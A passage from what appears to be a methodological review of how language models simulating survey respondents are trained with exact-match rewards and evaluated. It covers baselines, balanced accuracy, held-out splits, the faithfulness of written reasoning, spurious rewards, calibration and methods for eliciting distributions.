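The other part names a group defined by one attribute and uses questions on which groups differ a lot. On those questions, five leading models all scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower for the named groups than for the general population. The drop was largest for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and smallest for those defined by gender (1.2 points). A model that used only the base rates would show such a drop, but so would one that exaggerated the differences between groups. Scoring the general population's real distribution as a baseline for each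 group would help distinguish these two cases.

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli et al., 2026) used a finer set of baselines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet received the question alone, with the country ("You are from USA"), or with one attribute of the group ("You are Male"). The table gives the average total variation distance from the real groups' answers on five surveys. The two marked SocSci210 come from a collection of social-science studies.

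| Survey | Question only | Country | One attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 0.169 | 0.160 | 0.151 |
| OpinionQA, guns | 0.189 | 0.173 | 0.178 |
| OpinionQA, gender | 0.171 | 0.139 | 0.130 |
| SocSci210, gender | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.323 |
| SocSci210, inequality | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.204 |

The attribute would seem to help on four of the five surveys without the country baseline, but knowing only that the respondents are American gives most of that improvement. On inequality, the attribute did no better than the country, and on guns it did slightly worse. The small differences are uncertain because Lee and colleagues ran most conditions only once. Many of the groups, such as men or people aged 30 to 49, may also have opinions close to the general public's, which would leave little for the attribute to add.

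They then replaced the single attribute with detailed personas that a model had written from people's movie reviews, shopping histories or answers to other surveys. The personas beat the single attribute in only 4 of 30 comparisons, so a longer description of a person is not necessarily more informative.

### What accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro-F1 penalize

Accuracy counts every prediction equally, so the common labels dominate it. *Balanced accuracy* takes the share of correct predictions among the cases with each label, called recall, and averages these shares over the labels. A rare label then counts as much as a common one. *Macro-F1* also averages over labels, but for each it uses

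$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $R$ is recall and $P$ is precision, the share of the model's predictions of that label that are right. It penalizes a model both for missing a label and for predicting it too often.

Suppose 70 of 100 cases have the label "supports", 20 have "opposes" and 10 have "either". A model that always predicts "supports" has an accuracy of 0.70, but a balanced accuracy of 0.33 and a macro-F1 of 0.27. Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 therefore expose a model that relies on the label prior. Shuffling the options so that each letter is correct equally often exposes a model that favors one letter.

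None of this detects a model that has memorized each question's majority answer. Suppose there are ten questions with options A and B. On five of them 80% of people choose A, and on the other five 80% choose B, so A and B are equally common overall. A model that always gives the majority answer scores 0.80 on accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro-F1 without using any information about who is answering.

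Computing balanced accuracy within each question and then averaging over questions fixes this. The memorizing model gets full recall on one option and none on the other, for a score of 0.50. The gain from using the viewpoint is also easier to see. In the earlier example of two equal groups of which 80% and 40% say "yes", using the group's name raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70, but balanced accuracy from 0.50 to 0.71.

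Balanced accuracy within questions is a good diagnostic but a poor goal, because it rewards predicting the answer that is most overrepresented in a group, even when few members give it. For example, most people in both parties want no reduction in Social Security benefits, but the share is slightly smaller among Republicans. With equal numbers of each party, the best prediction for Republicans under this measure is therefore that they accept a reduction.

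Measures that correct for chance agreement can also show that a model does more than repeat majority answers, but not that it beats a simple regression. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict two vaccine attitudes for each of 340 Americans from six demographic facts. They scored the predictions with weighted kappa, which is zero for any predictor that gives everyone the same answer to a question. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.43, so they were doing more than repeating majority answers. A regression on the same six facts scored 0.34 on one question and 0.48 on the other, and the models fell clearly below it in four of six comparisons.

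Kappa can also rise just because predictions become more varied. When Huang and Lee compared prompt versions, kappa rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, but mean squared error also rose in eight of those. On one question, more formal prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa while moving its overall distribution further from the human one.

### What to hold out

The easiest way to split a survey is by respondent, with the same questions in the training and test sets. A model can then memorize the majority answer to each question, both overall and within each group, and these answers will usually hold in the test set. Chen and colleagues' lookup table did this. Such a split can still show whether a model uses information about the individual, as long as the baselines include a lookup table or a regression with the same inputs.

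Holding out whole groups prevents a model from using memorized answers for those groups, but it can still use each question's majority answer. A model that has learned to answer "more" from Democrats and independents will also be right about an unseen group that mostly says "more". The informative questions are those on which the held-out group's majority answer differs from that of the training groups. A model can also reuse answers from a similar group, such as "Liberal" for "Democrat". A random split of question-group pairs is a weaker test still, because most test questions will have appeared in training with other groups.

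On new questions, the model can't rely on memorized base rates. It can still use the label prior, favor certain positions, or guess the common answer from the wording. It can also apply a general rule, such as "conservatives want less government". Such a rule uses the viewpoint and often gives the right answer, so testing whether the model knows more than this requires questions on which the rule fails.

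The held-out questions must also not be rewordings of training questions. Meister and colleagues found that a single OpinionQA survey can contain many variants of the same question, so a random split may put one variant in the training set and another in the test set. Holding out whole topics or polls avoids most of this overlap.

Lee and colleagues built personas from respondents' answers to some General Social Survey questions and used them to predict answers to the rest. With 20% of the questions and the respondents' true demographics, the personas did no better than a single attribute (0.154 against 0.153). With 80% of the questions, the personas did better in all three splits, averaging 0.134 against 0.149. The personas contained no answers to the test questions, so memorized answers from the persona data can't explain the gain.

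Testing on a new survey is the hardest of these tests because the wording, the answer options and often the population change. A model can still use broad rules about groups, and it can use memorized base rates if its pretraining data included the survey's published results. Different surveys also often contain nearly the same questions. Chen and colleagues used only General Social Survey data from 2016 onward, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk of memorization.

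A poor score on a new survey can also have causes other than a base-rate shortcut. When Lee and colleagues used personas from the OpinionQA gender survey to predict the General Social Survey, the distance (where lower is better) was 0.184, well above the 0.151 from a single attribute. This was partly because the pipeline had inferred people's demographics from their answers and put some personas in the wrong groups. Sorting them by their true demographics reduced the distance to 0.159.

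## What models learn from exact-match rewards on opinions and values

Two studies trained models with exact-match rewards on opinions or values and tested them on new questions. Zhang and colleagues trained one model to answer from whatever viewpoint the prompt names. Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs*, trained a separate model for each person or party. Reinforcement learning usually raised scores in both studies. But neither study compared its models with a predictor that gives the most common answer to each test question, so it is unclear how much of the improvement depended on using the viewpoint.

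### One model for many viewpoints

Zhang and colleagues tested two small open models, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Their simplest method was to prompt each model to reason step by step without fine-tuning it. They also fine-tuned each model on the correct answers alone (SFT), on answers preceded by the explanations in the *Value Kaleidoscope* data, and on answers preceded by reasoning from GPT-4.1 Mini. When GPT-4.1 Mini got an answer wrong, they gave it the right one and asked it to justify that answer. In the RLVR runs, each model wrote its own reasoning.

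The table gives their scores in percent, with "Bal." for balanced accuracy.

| Model and method | Value Kaleidoscope: accuracy | Bal. | Macro-F1 | OpinionQA: accuracy | Bal. | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 76.5 | 72.3 | 71.0 | 66.3 | 49.0 | 50.2 |
| Llama, prompted | 62.4 | 55.2 | 55.3 | 53.5 | 38.5 | 40.9 |
| Llama, SFT | 77.1 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 63.1 |
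| Llama, dataset explanations | 78.7 | 68.3 | 68.9 | – | – | – |
| Llama, GPT-4.1 Mini reasoning | 76.9 | 67.6 | 67.9 | 65.8 | 64.2 | 59.8 |
| Llama, RLVR | 81.1 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 74.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen, prompted | 65.5 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 55.7 | 44.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen, SFT | 78.8 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 60.5 | 61.2 |
| Qwen, dataset explanations | 79.4 | 69.7 | 70.3 | – | – | – |
| Qwen, GPT-4.1 Mini reasoning | 76.1 | 68.1 | 68.2 | 66.1 | 65.6 | 61.4 |
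| Qwen, RLVR | 81.3 | 71.9 | 72.7 | 70.2 | 74.4 | 67.4 |

RLVR gave both models their highest accuracy on both datasets. The best earlier result on *Value Kaleidoscope*, 63.3%, came from Modular Pluralism, in which the main model uses the outputs of a pool of models that represent different communities. That method had a harder task because it needs no labeled examples from the dataset.

The label prior can't explain the RLVR scores on *Value Kaleidoscope*. A model that always gave the same label would have a balanced accuracy of 33.3%, less than half of what the RLVR models reached. Zhang and colleagues report balanced accuracy both for all three labels and for only "supports" and "opposes", so it is also possible to calculate each model's recall on "either", meaning how often it recognized that label in the roughly 16% of cases where it was correct. For Llama after RLVR, the two figures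 are 71.6% and 89.1%, so its recall was 3 × 71.6 − 2 × 89.1, or about 37%. The same calculation gives 32% before training, 26% after SFT and 54% for GPT-4.1. RLVR didn't stop Llama from predicting "either", although Llama still missed almost two-thirds of the cases where it was correct.

Part of RLVR's lead over SFT may come from how Zhang and colleagues sampled the models' answers. They used a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely answers but still sometimes produces others. If an SFT model gives the correct one of two options a probability of 70%, at this temperature it outputs that option only 77% of the time. RLVR removes those misses by pushing the probability toward 100%. Scoring each model's most likely answer would remove this advantage.

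The two Qwen runs also started from different models, SFT from the base version and RLVR from the Instruct version, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Both Llama runs started from the same base model, so comparing them better isolates the effect of the training method.

For Qwen on OpinionQA, RLVR beat SFT by only 0.8 points in accuracy but by 13.9 points in balanced accuracy, which looks odd. The options change from question to question and the models answer with a letter, so balanced accuracy presumably averages recall over the letters A, B, C and so on. Each letter counts equally, including letters that are rarely correct because few questions have that many options. Suppose there are five letters and E is correct in 1% of cases. If recall on E rises from 10% to 80% and nothing else changes, accuracy goes up by 0.7 points and balanced accuracy by 14.

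The pattern suggests that the RLVR model was less biased toward common letters than the SFT model. It provides little evidence about whether the models used viewpoints, because a model that gave every group the question's majority answer would also get many of the rare letters right.

One or two questions could account for the whole gain. OpinionQA pairs each question with about 61 groups, so the roughly 9,000 test cases cover only about 150 questions if the split keeps each question together. On a question where nearly all groups prefer option E, a model gains or loses about 60 cases at once. The paper's significance test treats the cases as independent, which exaggerates the certainty of small differences such as Qwen's 0.8 points.

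Zhang and colleagues appear to have kept all examples of a question in the same split. They state in their appendix that no scenario appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets, and in their OpinionQA example, "scenario" refers to the survey question. The test questions should therefore not appear in training with other groups, so the models couldn't have memorized the majority answers to them. But the researchers describe the split as a random sample of examples and don't explain how the sampling kept questions apart or whether it accounted for OpinionQA's many reworded questions.

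The paper leaves out the baselines that would measure the base-rate shortcut. OpinionQA includes the whole public's answers to every question, so Zhang and colleagues could have scored the question-majority baseline without training anything. They also didn't test the models without giving them a viewpoint, or train one on the question alone. If most groups share the public's most common answer on most questions, the question-majority baseline could come close to or exceed Llama's 72.3%.

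### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

The paragraph of reasoning before each answer seems to show that the model used the viewpoint. To test whether the reasoning matched the answer, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the question, the options and the paragraph, but not the viewpoint, and asked it to choose the answer that fit best. They called the reasoning faithful if Claude chose the same answer as the original model. The table shows how often it did, in samples of 1,000 cases from each dataset.

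| Source of the reasoning | Value Kaleidoscope | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 96.2% | 95.7% |
| Llama, prompted | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Llama, dataset explanations | 82.2% | – |
| Llama, GPT-4.1 Mini reasoning | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| Llama, RLVR | 77.3% | 70.3% |

On OpinionQA, Llama's agreement fell from 79.1% before training to 70.3% after RLVR, even though its accuracy rose by almost 19 points. The samples are large enough that the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

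Zhang and colleagues think RLVR encourages the model to weigh more viewpoints, which hides its main position from the reader. They found that Claude chose "either" in 58.6% of the disagreements on *Value Kaleidoscope*, far more often than that label is correct. They also read 20 of the paragraphs, and all contained hedges such as "on the other hand" or "with reservations".

This evidence comes from *Value Kaleidoscope*, where agreement didn't fall, and Zhang and colleagues report no similar analysis for OpinionQA, where it did. They also don't report how often Llama hedged before training, so it is unclear whether RLVR added the hedges or Llama already wrote that way.

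The rival explanation is that the answer doesn't depend much on the text. One of the paper's own examples fits this better. It asks whether the value of autonomy supports diverting a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. The trained Llama writes that the person never consented, then concludes that autonomy "supports the situation, but with some reservations". Its answer on the next line is "oppose", which the dataset counts as correct. Zhang and colleagues present the example as a sign of pluralism, but the conclusion contradicts the answer. (A single example can't show how common this is.)

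The reward allows such mismatches. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) shows that the optimal policy under RLVR with a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every response with a correct answer by the same factor, whatever its reasoning. A style of reasoning that leads to correct answers more often still becomes more likely, because more of its responses earn the reward. Reasoning that doesn't affect the answer becomes neither more nor less likely, so training doesn't particularly tend to remove it.

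Claude's agreement can't show which explanation is right, because the test measures whether a reader can recover the answer from the text, not whether the model used the text to produce the answer. The text also reveals the viewpoint that the test was supposed to hide. Llama's sample paragraph for a liberal begins "As a liberal, I believe", so Claude could have guessed a typical liberal's answer without considering the argument.

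A model that picks an answer first and then writes a good justification would get a perfect agreement score. The Llama trained on GPT-4.1 Mini's reasoning comes close, with 94.6% agreement on OpinionQA, and some of its training texts were justifications that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote after seeing the answer. This Llama was less accurate than the model trained on answers alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning outweigh the few answer tokens during training.

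The accuracy scores show that models can do most of the task without written reasoning. When fine-tuned on answers alone, Llama reached 67.7% on OpinionQA and Qwen reached 69.4%, compared with 72.3% and 70.2% with RLVR. An RLVR run in which the model outputs only a letter would separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the reward, but the paper doesn't include one.

More recent work also gives reason to distrust such texts. *Choose Your Lens* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes a form of motivated reasoning in which models invent convenient facts to justify the stance they have been asked to take. One would expect this if the stance comes first, although a model could also rely on a fact it has invented. Berdoz and colleagues found that their models' reasoning mostly stayed on topic and matched the answer, with some exceptions. Asked whether legalizing same-sex marriage is a good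 thing, one model switched to the need for areas free of street prostitution, which is no reason to favor legalization, and then answered yes.

A more direct test would change the text the model writes before its answer and see whether the answer changes too. For example, researchers could prompt the model as a liberal, replace its paragraph with the one it wrote as a conservative, and let it answer. If it still gives the liberal answer, the paragraph made little difference.

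### One model for each person or party

Berdoz and colleagues left the viewpoint out of the prompt entirely. They told each model only that it was the "digital twin" of a Swiss, German or American voter, so everything it learned about the particular person or party had to come from the rewards and training examples. They used three sets of answers:

| Data | Whose answers | Training questions | Test questions | Options |
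|---|---|---|---|---|
| smartvote, a Swiss voting guide | 18 candidates | 48 | 12, one per topic | Yes, no |
| Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting guide | 6 parties | 646–760 | 30, from a different guide | Yes, neutral, no |
| American National Election Studies (ANES) | 21 respondents | 67 | 12 | Yes, neutral, no |

The reward combined exact-match accuracy with format and length terms. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a correctly formatted response earned up to 1 more. The program also subtracted 0.01 for each token by which the reasoning missed a target length, so missing it by 100 tokens lowered the reward as much as a wrong answer did. There was no KL penalty.

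GRPO started either from the original model or from one that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on examples with reasons. Llama 3.1 70B wrote these reasons for the Swiss and American data, while the German guide includes the parties' own comments. Berdoz and colleagues also tested in-context learning, which puts the person's other answers in the prompt, and ORPO, which trains a model to prefer some responses over others. The table shows macro-F1 in percent.

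| Data | Model | In-context | ORPO | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.0 | 43.5 | 63.4 | 55.1 | **66.9** |
| Swiss | Qwen3 8B | 60.5 | 23.9 | 61.1 | 60.6 | **65.1** |
| Swiss | Magistral 24B | 66.2 | 23.3 | 67.6 | 60.6 | **70.7** |
| German | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2 | 43.3 | 49.0 | 37.3 | **52.5** |
| German | Qwen3 8B | 26.2 | 25.3 | 42.9 | 31.4 | **49.4** |
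| German | Magistral 24B | 26.2 | 24.7 | 51.9 | 51.0 | **53.2** |
| American | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.2 | 34.8 | **42.8** | 34.6 | 40.7 |
| American | Qwen3 8B | 23.2 | 27.0 | 35.1 | 31.5 | **38.4** |
| American | Magistral 24B | 19.2 | 24.3 | 39.2 | 43.8 | **45.4** |

Random guessing scores 50.0 on the Swiss data and 33.3 on the others. A majority baseline, which always repeats the person's or party's most common answer in training, scores 37.4, 27.4 and 23.0.

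Fine-tuning followed by GRPO scored highest in eight of the nine rows, typically 3 to 6 points ahead of fine-tuning alone. The paper's error bars understate the uncertainty in that margin because they cover only the randomness from sampling each model's answers eight times. The Swiss scores are based on 216 answers, and an accuracy of 70% on that many has a standard error of about 3 points. The combined method also had two rounds of 800 training steps, while fine-tuning alone had one, so more fine-tuning might have helped as much as the reward did.

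#### Could a model learn to say yes?

Because the person is the same in every prompt, a model can earn reward by learning how often that person says yes. This shortcut scores poorly on macro-F1, but the reward is based on accuracy.

The paper's accuracy table repeats the macro-F1 figures for the majority baseline, apparently by mistake, but the correct values are easy to estimate. On yes/no questions, a constant answer that is right a share $s$ of the time has a macro-F1 of $s/(1+s)$, so the Swiss figure of 37.4 corresponds to an accuracy of about 60%. The parties' answer counts give about 61% for the German data. The American figure works out at around 53%, assuming each respondent gave all three answers in the test. Here is how Llama compares:

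| Data | Most common answer (estimate) | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | 60% | 67.2% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| German | 61% | 68.3% | 60.6% | 75.1% |
| American | 53% | 58.8% | 52.4% | 59.2% |

On the German and American data, Llama trained with GRPO alone was no more accurate than a majority baseline that gives the same answer every time. Its macro-F1 was about 10 points higher than the baseline's, so it must have learned something besides repeating one answer. When Llama was fine-tuned before GRPO, it beat the baseline by 14 points on the German data. Repeating one answer was also less useful in training there, since no party gave its most common answer to more than 56% of the training questions.

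An experiment with inverted answers gives some evidence that Llama learned more than the habit. Berdoz and colleagues flipped every answer in the Swiss training and test data and retrained Llama, so a candidate who had said yes to 60% of the questions now said no to 60%. A model that learned only the habit would score the same as before. Instead, left-wing candidates became harder to predict on average and right-wing candidates easier, so the content of the answers made a difference.

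Inverted right-wing candidates still scored below the original left-wing ones, and inverted left-wing candidates fell to about the original right-wing level. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that left-leaning profiles may be easier to model.

A bias toward yes could also contribute. In the German test questions, the Greens answered yes 73% of the time and the far-right AfD 30%. If left-wing Swiss candidates also answered yes more often, inverting their answers would make them mostly no, and a model that initially tends to answer yes would do worse on those candidates. The paper doesn't give the candidates' yes rates, so this is only a possibility.

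The Swiss data would also allow a stronger baseline than the paper's. All the candidates in the election received the same questions, so a lookup table could answer each question with the most common answer from the candidate's party. Without this comparison, a good score may reflect the party's position rather than anything about the individual.

The models' errors moved candidates toward the middle. When Berdoz and colleagues replaced the candidates' real test answers with the models' predictions, right-wing candidates moved left, and left-wing and centrist candidates moved right. Falling back on common answers would have this effect, but random mistakes would too.

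#### The trouble with "Neutral"

Fine-tuning alone did best only for Llama on the American data. There, adding GRPO lowered macro-F1 from 42.8 to 40.7 but slightly raised accuracy, from 58.8% to 59.2%. Accuracy rose much more, from 62.5% to 71.4%, on the questions that respondents didn't answer with "Neutral". GRPO must therefore have made the model much worse at predicting "Neutral", which explains the mixed result. The paper's regressions imply that about 22% of the test answers were neutral, which would mean that the model's recall on them fell from roughly 46% to 16%.

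This is what an exact-match reward should do when an answer is seldom the most likely one.

"Neutral" was the hardest answer for this Llama model to predict in the American data. Accuracy was almost 9 points lower for each 10-point increase in a respondent's share of neutral answers. Respondents on the right gave the most neutral answers, which partly explains the model's lower accuracy for them, but a gap between left and right remained after Berdoz and colleagues removed those answers.

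The reward is only one cause. A neutral answer can mean that someone is unsure, is indifferent or prefers not to commit, and knowing the person's politics does little to help a model predict any of these. Berdoz and colleagues also created some of the neutral answers by converting longer scales to three options. For instance, "About half the time" became "Neutral". When they used a looser conversion that counted this answer as yes, Llama's macro-F1 rose from 40.7 to 45.3.

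### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Higher accuracy after RLVR doesn't prove that the model learned from the correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. On a benchmark of 500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points when rewarded for correct answers, 24.1 when rewarded only for wrong answers, and 21.4 when rewarded at random.

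The effect depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse, but the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B clearly improved when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues used the Instruct version of that model, so a control for this effect matters more for their Qwen results than for their Llama results.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a response's probability. They argue that clipping favors what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python code while solving a problem, without running it. Its solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Spurious rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65% to over 90%.

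*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the gains to problems that Qwen had seen in pretraining. According to a review of the debate, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the benchmark's problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that a newer model, Qwen3-8B, also gained from incorrect rewards, while Llama and OLMo did not.

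*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the memorization account because the data it trains on probably doesn't overlap with Qwen's training data. It finds that random rewards mainly change how concentrated the model's probabilities are.

Writing code won't help a model answer a survey, but the other two mechanisms could matter. If random rewards concentrate a model's probabilities on its most likely answer, that alone can raise accuracy on opinion questions. Memorized survey results could also help. In both cases, the model could become more accurate without using the viewpoint more than before.

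RLVR needed less training data than the other methods, which is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. Zhang and colleagues found that Llama trained with RLVR matched the other methods' validation accuracy with only 25–30% of the training examples on OpinionQA and 10–20% on *Value Kaleidoscope*. They credit the 16 responses that GRPO samples for each prompt. The reward may instead have mostly brought out knowledge the model already had, which should take fewer examples than learning it from scratch.

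The gains from random rewards also vary a lot between runs. In one experiment in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, 16 training runs used the same responses to arithmetic problems but different random rewards. The best run raised an OLMo-2 model from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. In another experiment, random tokens replaced the questions. The best run still went from 20.5% to 68.5% when the prompt kept its instruction to solve a math problem, but no run got above 23% without that instruction. A prompt that tells a model to answer a survey as a particular person might have a similar effect, whatever the reward.

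### Shuffled viewpoints and random rewards

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Berdoz and colleagues trained a model with random rewards or shuffled viewpoints, the two controls that would most help explain their results.

To test random rewards, researchers would repeat the training with the same prompts and settings but decide each reward by a coin toss. Any gain would have to come from the model's existing knowledge, from more concentrated probabilities, or from practice with the task. Because the outcome varies so much, they would need several runs and should report the average, not just the best.

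Shuffling the viewpoints removes less, because each question keeps its base rates and loses only the link between groups and answers. Within each question, researchers would randomly reassign the correct answers among the groups, so that the answer for "Liberal" might now belong to "Conservative". They would then test the model on the real pairs. In the earlier example of two equal groups, where 80% of one and 40% of the other say yes, the best policy after shuffling would score 0.60, against 0.70 after training on the real pairs. If the two training runs end with the same score, the model gained nothing from the link between viewpoints and answers.

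Results from Wilson and colleagues on mathematics suggest that the model would not simply ignore the shuffled answers as noise. When they flipped up to 30% of the correctness labels at random, the average update still pointed in the same direction because the errors canceled out. When they flipped 20% by a rule based on response length, the update's cosine similarity with the correct one dropped to 0.29. Shuffled viewpoints should produce systematic errors like those from the length rule, since they replace dissenting groups' answers with more common ones across many questions.

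The comparison also needs the untrained model's score. A model that already uses viewpoints could lose that ability if shuffled training penalizes using them. The gap between the two runs would then include that loss as well as what normal training taught.

Berdoz and colleagues train each model on only one person, so the test needs two versions. The first shuffles a candidate's own answers across questions, which keeps the number of yeses but removes the candidate's positions, so a model can learn only how often the candidate says yes. The second gives each question the answer of a randomly chosen candidate, so a model can learn what candidates in general tend to say but nothing about this one. A model trained on the real answers should outperform both.

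Wang and colleagues shuffled whole demographic profiles between respondents, but only in the test prompts. This can show whether a finished model uses the profile, but not whether training with a reward caused it to. Shuffling during training requires at least one more run per model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that all the experiments in their paper would take 1,500 to 2,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, so the extra computation would be modest.

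## Why good calibration does not show that the viewpoint was used

An exact-match reward makes a model commit to one answer, but a model can also give a probability for each answer. Its probabilities are *calibrated* if they match observed frequencies. For example, "yes" should be the actual answer in 60% of the cases where the model gives it a 60% probability. A model that gives everyone the question's base rates is perfectly calibrated, so good calibration doesn't show that a model understands the people it is predicting.

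### What the viewpoint adds to the score

A *scoring rule* grades a stated probability against the actual answer. A rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability of "yes", $f$, and the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower is better. If a share $p$ of people say "yes", the expected score is

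$$p(1-f)^2+(1-p)f^2=p(1-p)+(f-p)^2$$

This is lowest when $f=p$, so the Brier score is proper. *Log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual answer, is also proper. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does, and it is infinite if the forecaster gives the actual answer a probability of zero.

The average Brier score splits into three parts:

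$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_f n_f(f-\bar y_f)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_f n_f(\bar y_f-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $n_f$ is the number of cases, out of $N$, in which the forecaster said $f$. The share of "yes" answers is $\bar y_f$ in those cases and $\bar y$ overall. Reliability measures miscalibration, so it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Resolution is higher when the share of "yes" answers varies more across the forecaster's different predictions. Uncertainty depends only on the answers, so no forecaster can change it.

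Take again the two equal groups in which 80% and 40% say "yes". Uncertainty is 0.24, and the table shows how three forecasters score.

| Forecaster | Says for group 1 | Says for group 2 | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the group | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Knows both groups' shares | 80% | 40% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Exaggerates the difference | 95% | 10% | 0.056 | 0.04 | 0.256 |

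The top two forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but their scores differ by 0.04. This difference comes from using the viewpoint and is entirely a difference in resolution. Their log losses are 0.971 and 0.846 bits, so using the viewpoint reduces log loss by about 0.125 bits per answer. An exact-match score can miss this difference entirely, as the earlier accuracy figures for these groups showed.

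The exaggerating forecaster uses the viewpoint just as much as the one that knows the shares, but it scores worse than the one that ignores the group. So a poor Brier score doesn't prove that a model didn't use the viewpoint, and researchers need to report the parts of the score separately.

With more than one question, resolution can also come from differences between the questions' base rates. In the earlier example, 20% of one group and 40% of the other say "yes" to the second question. When that question is included, a forecaster that gives only each question's base rate, 60% for the first and 30% for the second, has a resolution of 0.0225 without using any viewpoint. One that also uses the group has 0.0475, so only the extra 0.025 comes from the viewpoint. Part of that 0.025 comes from the second question, even though using the group doesn't improve accuracy there.

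The forecaster that ignores groups predicts 60% for a group in which 80% answer "yes". Checking calibration separately for each group on each question reveals this error, but a calibration curve that pools everyone hides it.

A model's default answers, given without a viewpoint, are also a poor guide to how well it can follow one, because that ability can change while the defaults stay much the same. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side of cultural-value questions, such as individualism over collectivism. The models came to favor that side by default and became worse at answering from the other side when told to. Further training on recognizing which answer fits which side restored much of the lost ability but left the defaults mostly unchanged.

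Some researchers instead use "calibration" to mean whether a model's confidence matches how often its own answers are correct. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, give the example of an item on which 60% of people choose one label and 40% the other. A model that predicts the majority label with 100% confidence has no calibration error if the majority label counts as correct, but its confidence overestimates the share of people who chose that label by 40 percentage points.

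### Getting a distribution out of a model

A model's calibration also depends on how researchers obtain its probabilities. Meister and colleagues compared three methods: reading the probabilities the model assigned to the answer letters as its next token, asking it to write a sequence of 30 sampled answers, and asking it to state the percentages directly.

In a test of these methods on a biased coin, the model was told the probability of heads and asked to simulate flips. Its token probabilities were far from the probability it was given, even though it had all the information it needed. Its 30-flip sequences and the percentages it stated were much closer.

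The methods also gave different results on the survey and book questions. The table shows their average total variation distance from the human groups. A uniform guess scores 0.363.

| Model | Stated percentages | 30-answer sequence | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

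GPT-4 did worse than a uniform guess when judged by its token probabilities, but it was nearly the best model when judged by the percentages it stated. Much of the problem with the token probabilities was overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which flattens all the probabilities by the same rule, reduced GPT-4's distance to 0.273, but Llama's only to 0.469.

Meister and colleagues call the extra error in the sequences the *knowledge-to-simulation gap*. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Opus. Some of it is sampling noise, because even 30 draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. If that noise combines with a model's other errors as independent errors do, it accounts for roughly half of GPT-4's gap but less than a third of Opus's.

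The gap is larger when each answer comes from a separate call to the model. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. They tested eight prompts that asked for one sample at a time, including some with step-by-step reasoning, on five such tasks. The average distance from the target distribution was 0.43 to 0.52, depending on the prompt. Asking for the whole distribution in one call reduced the distance to 0.03. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) describes the same gap for coin flips and dice.

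Post-training seems to make it worse. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers released a model from every stage, the average distance when sampling rose from 0.236 after pretraining to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after RLVR. RLVR added the least, but each stage built on the one before, so these figures don't isolate its effect. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) also reports that current post-training can harm distributional alignment.

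Jang and colleagues then compared the two approaches on 100 OpinionQA questions. Having GPT-4o answer each question as 100 different personas gave a distance of 0.46 from the public's answers. Asking it once for the public's distribution, without personas, gave 0.22. The method that used no viewpoint matched better, so a close match to the whole public can't show that a model understands the groups within it.

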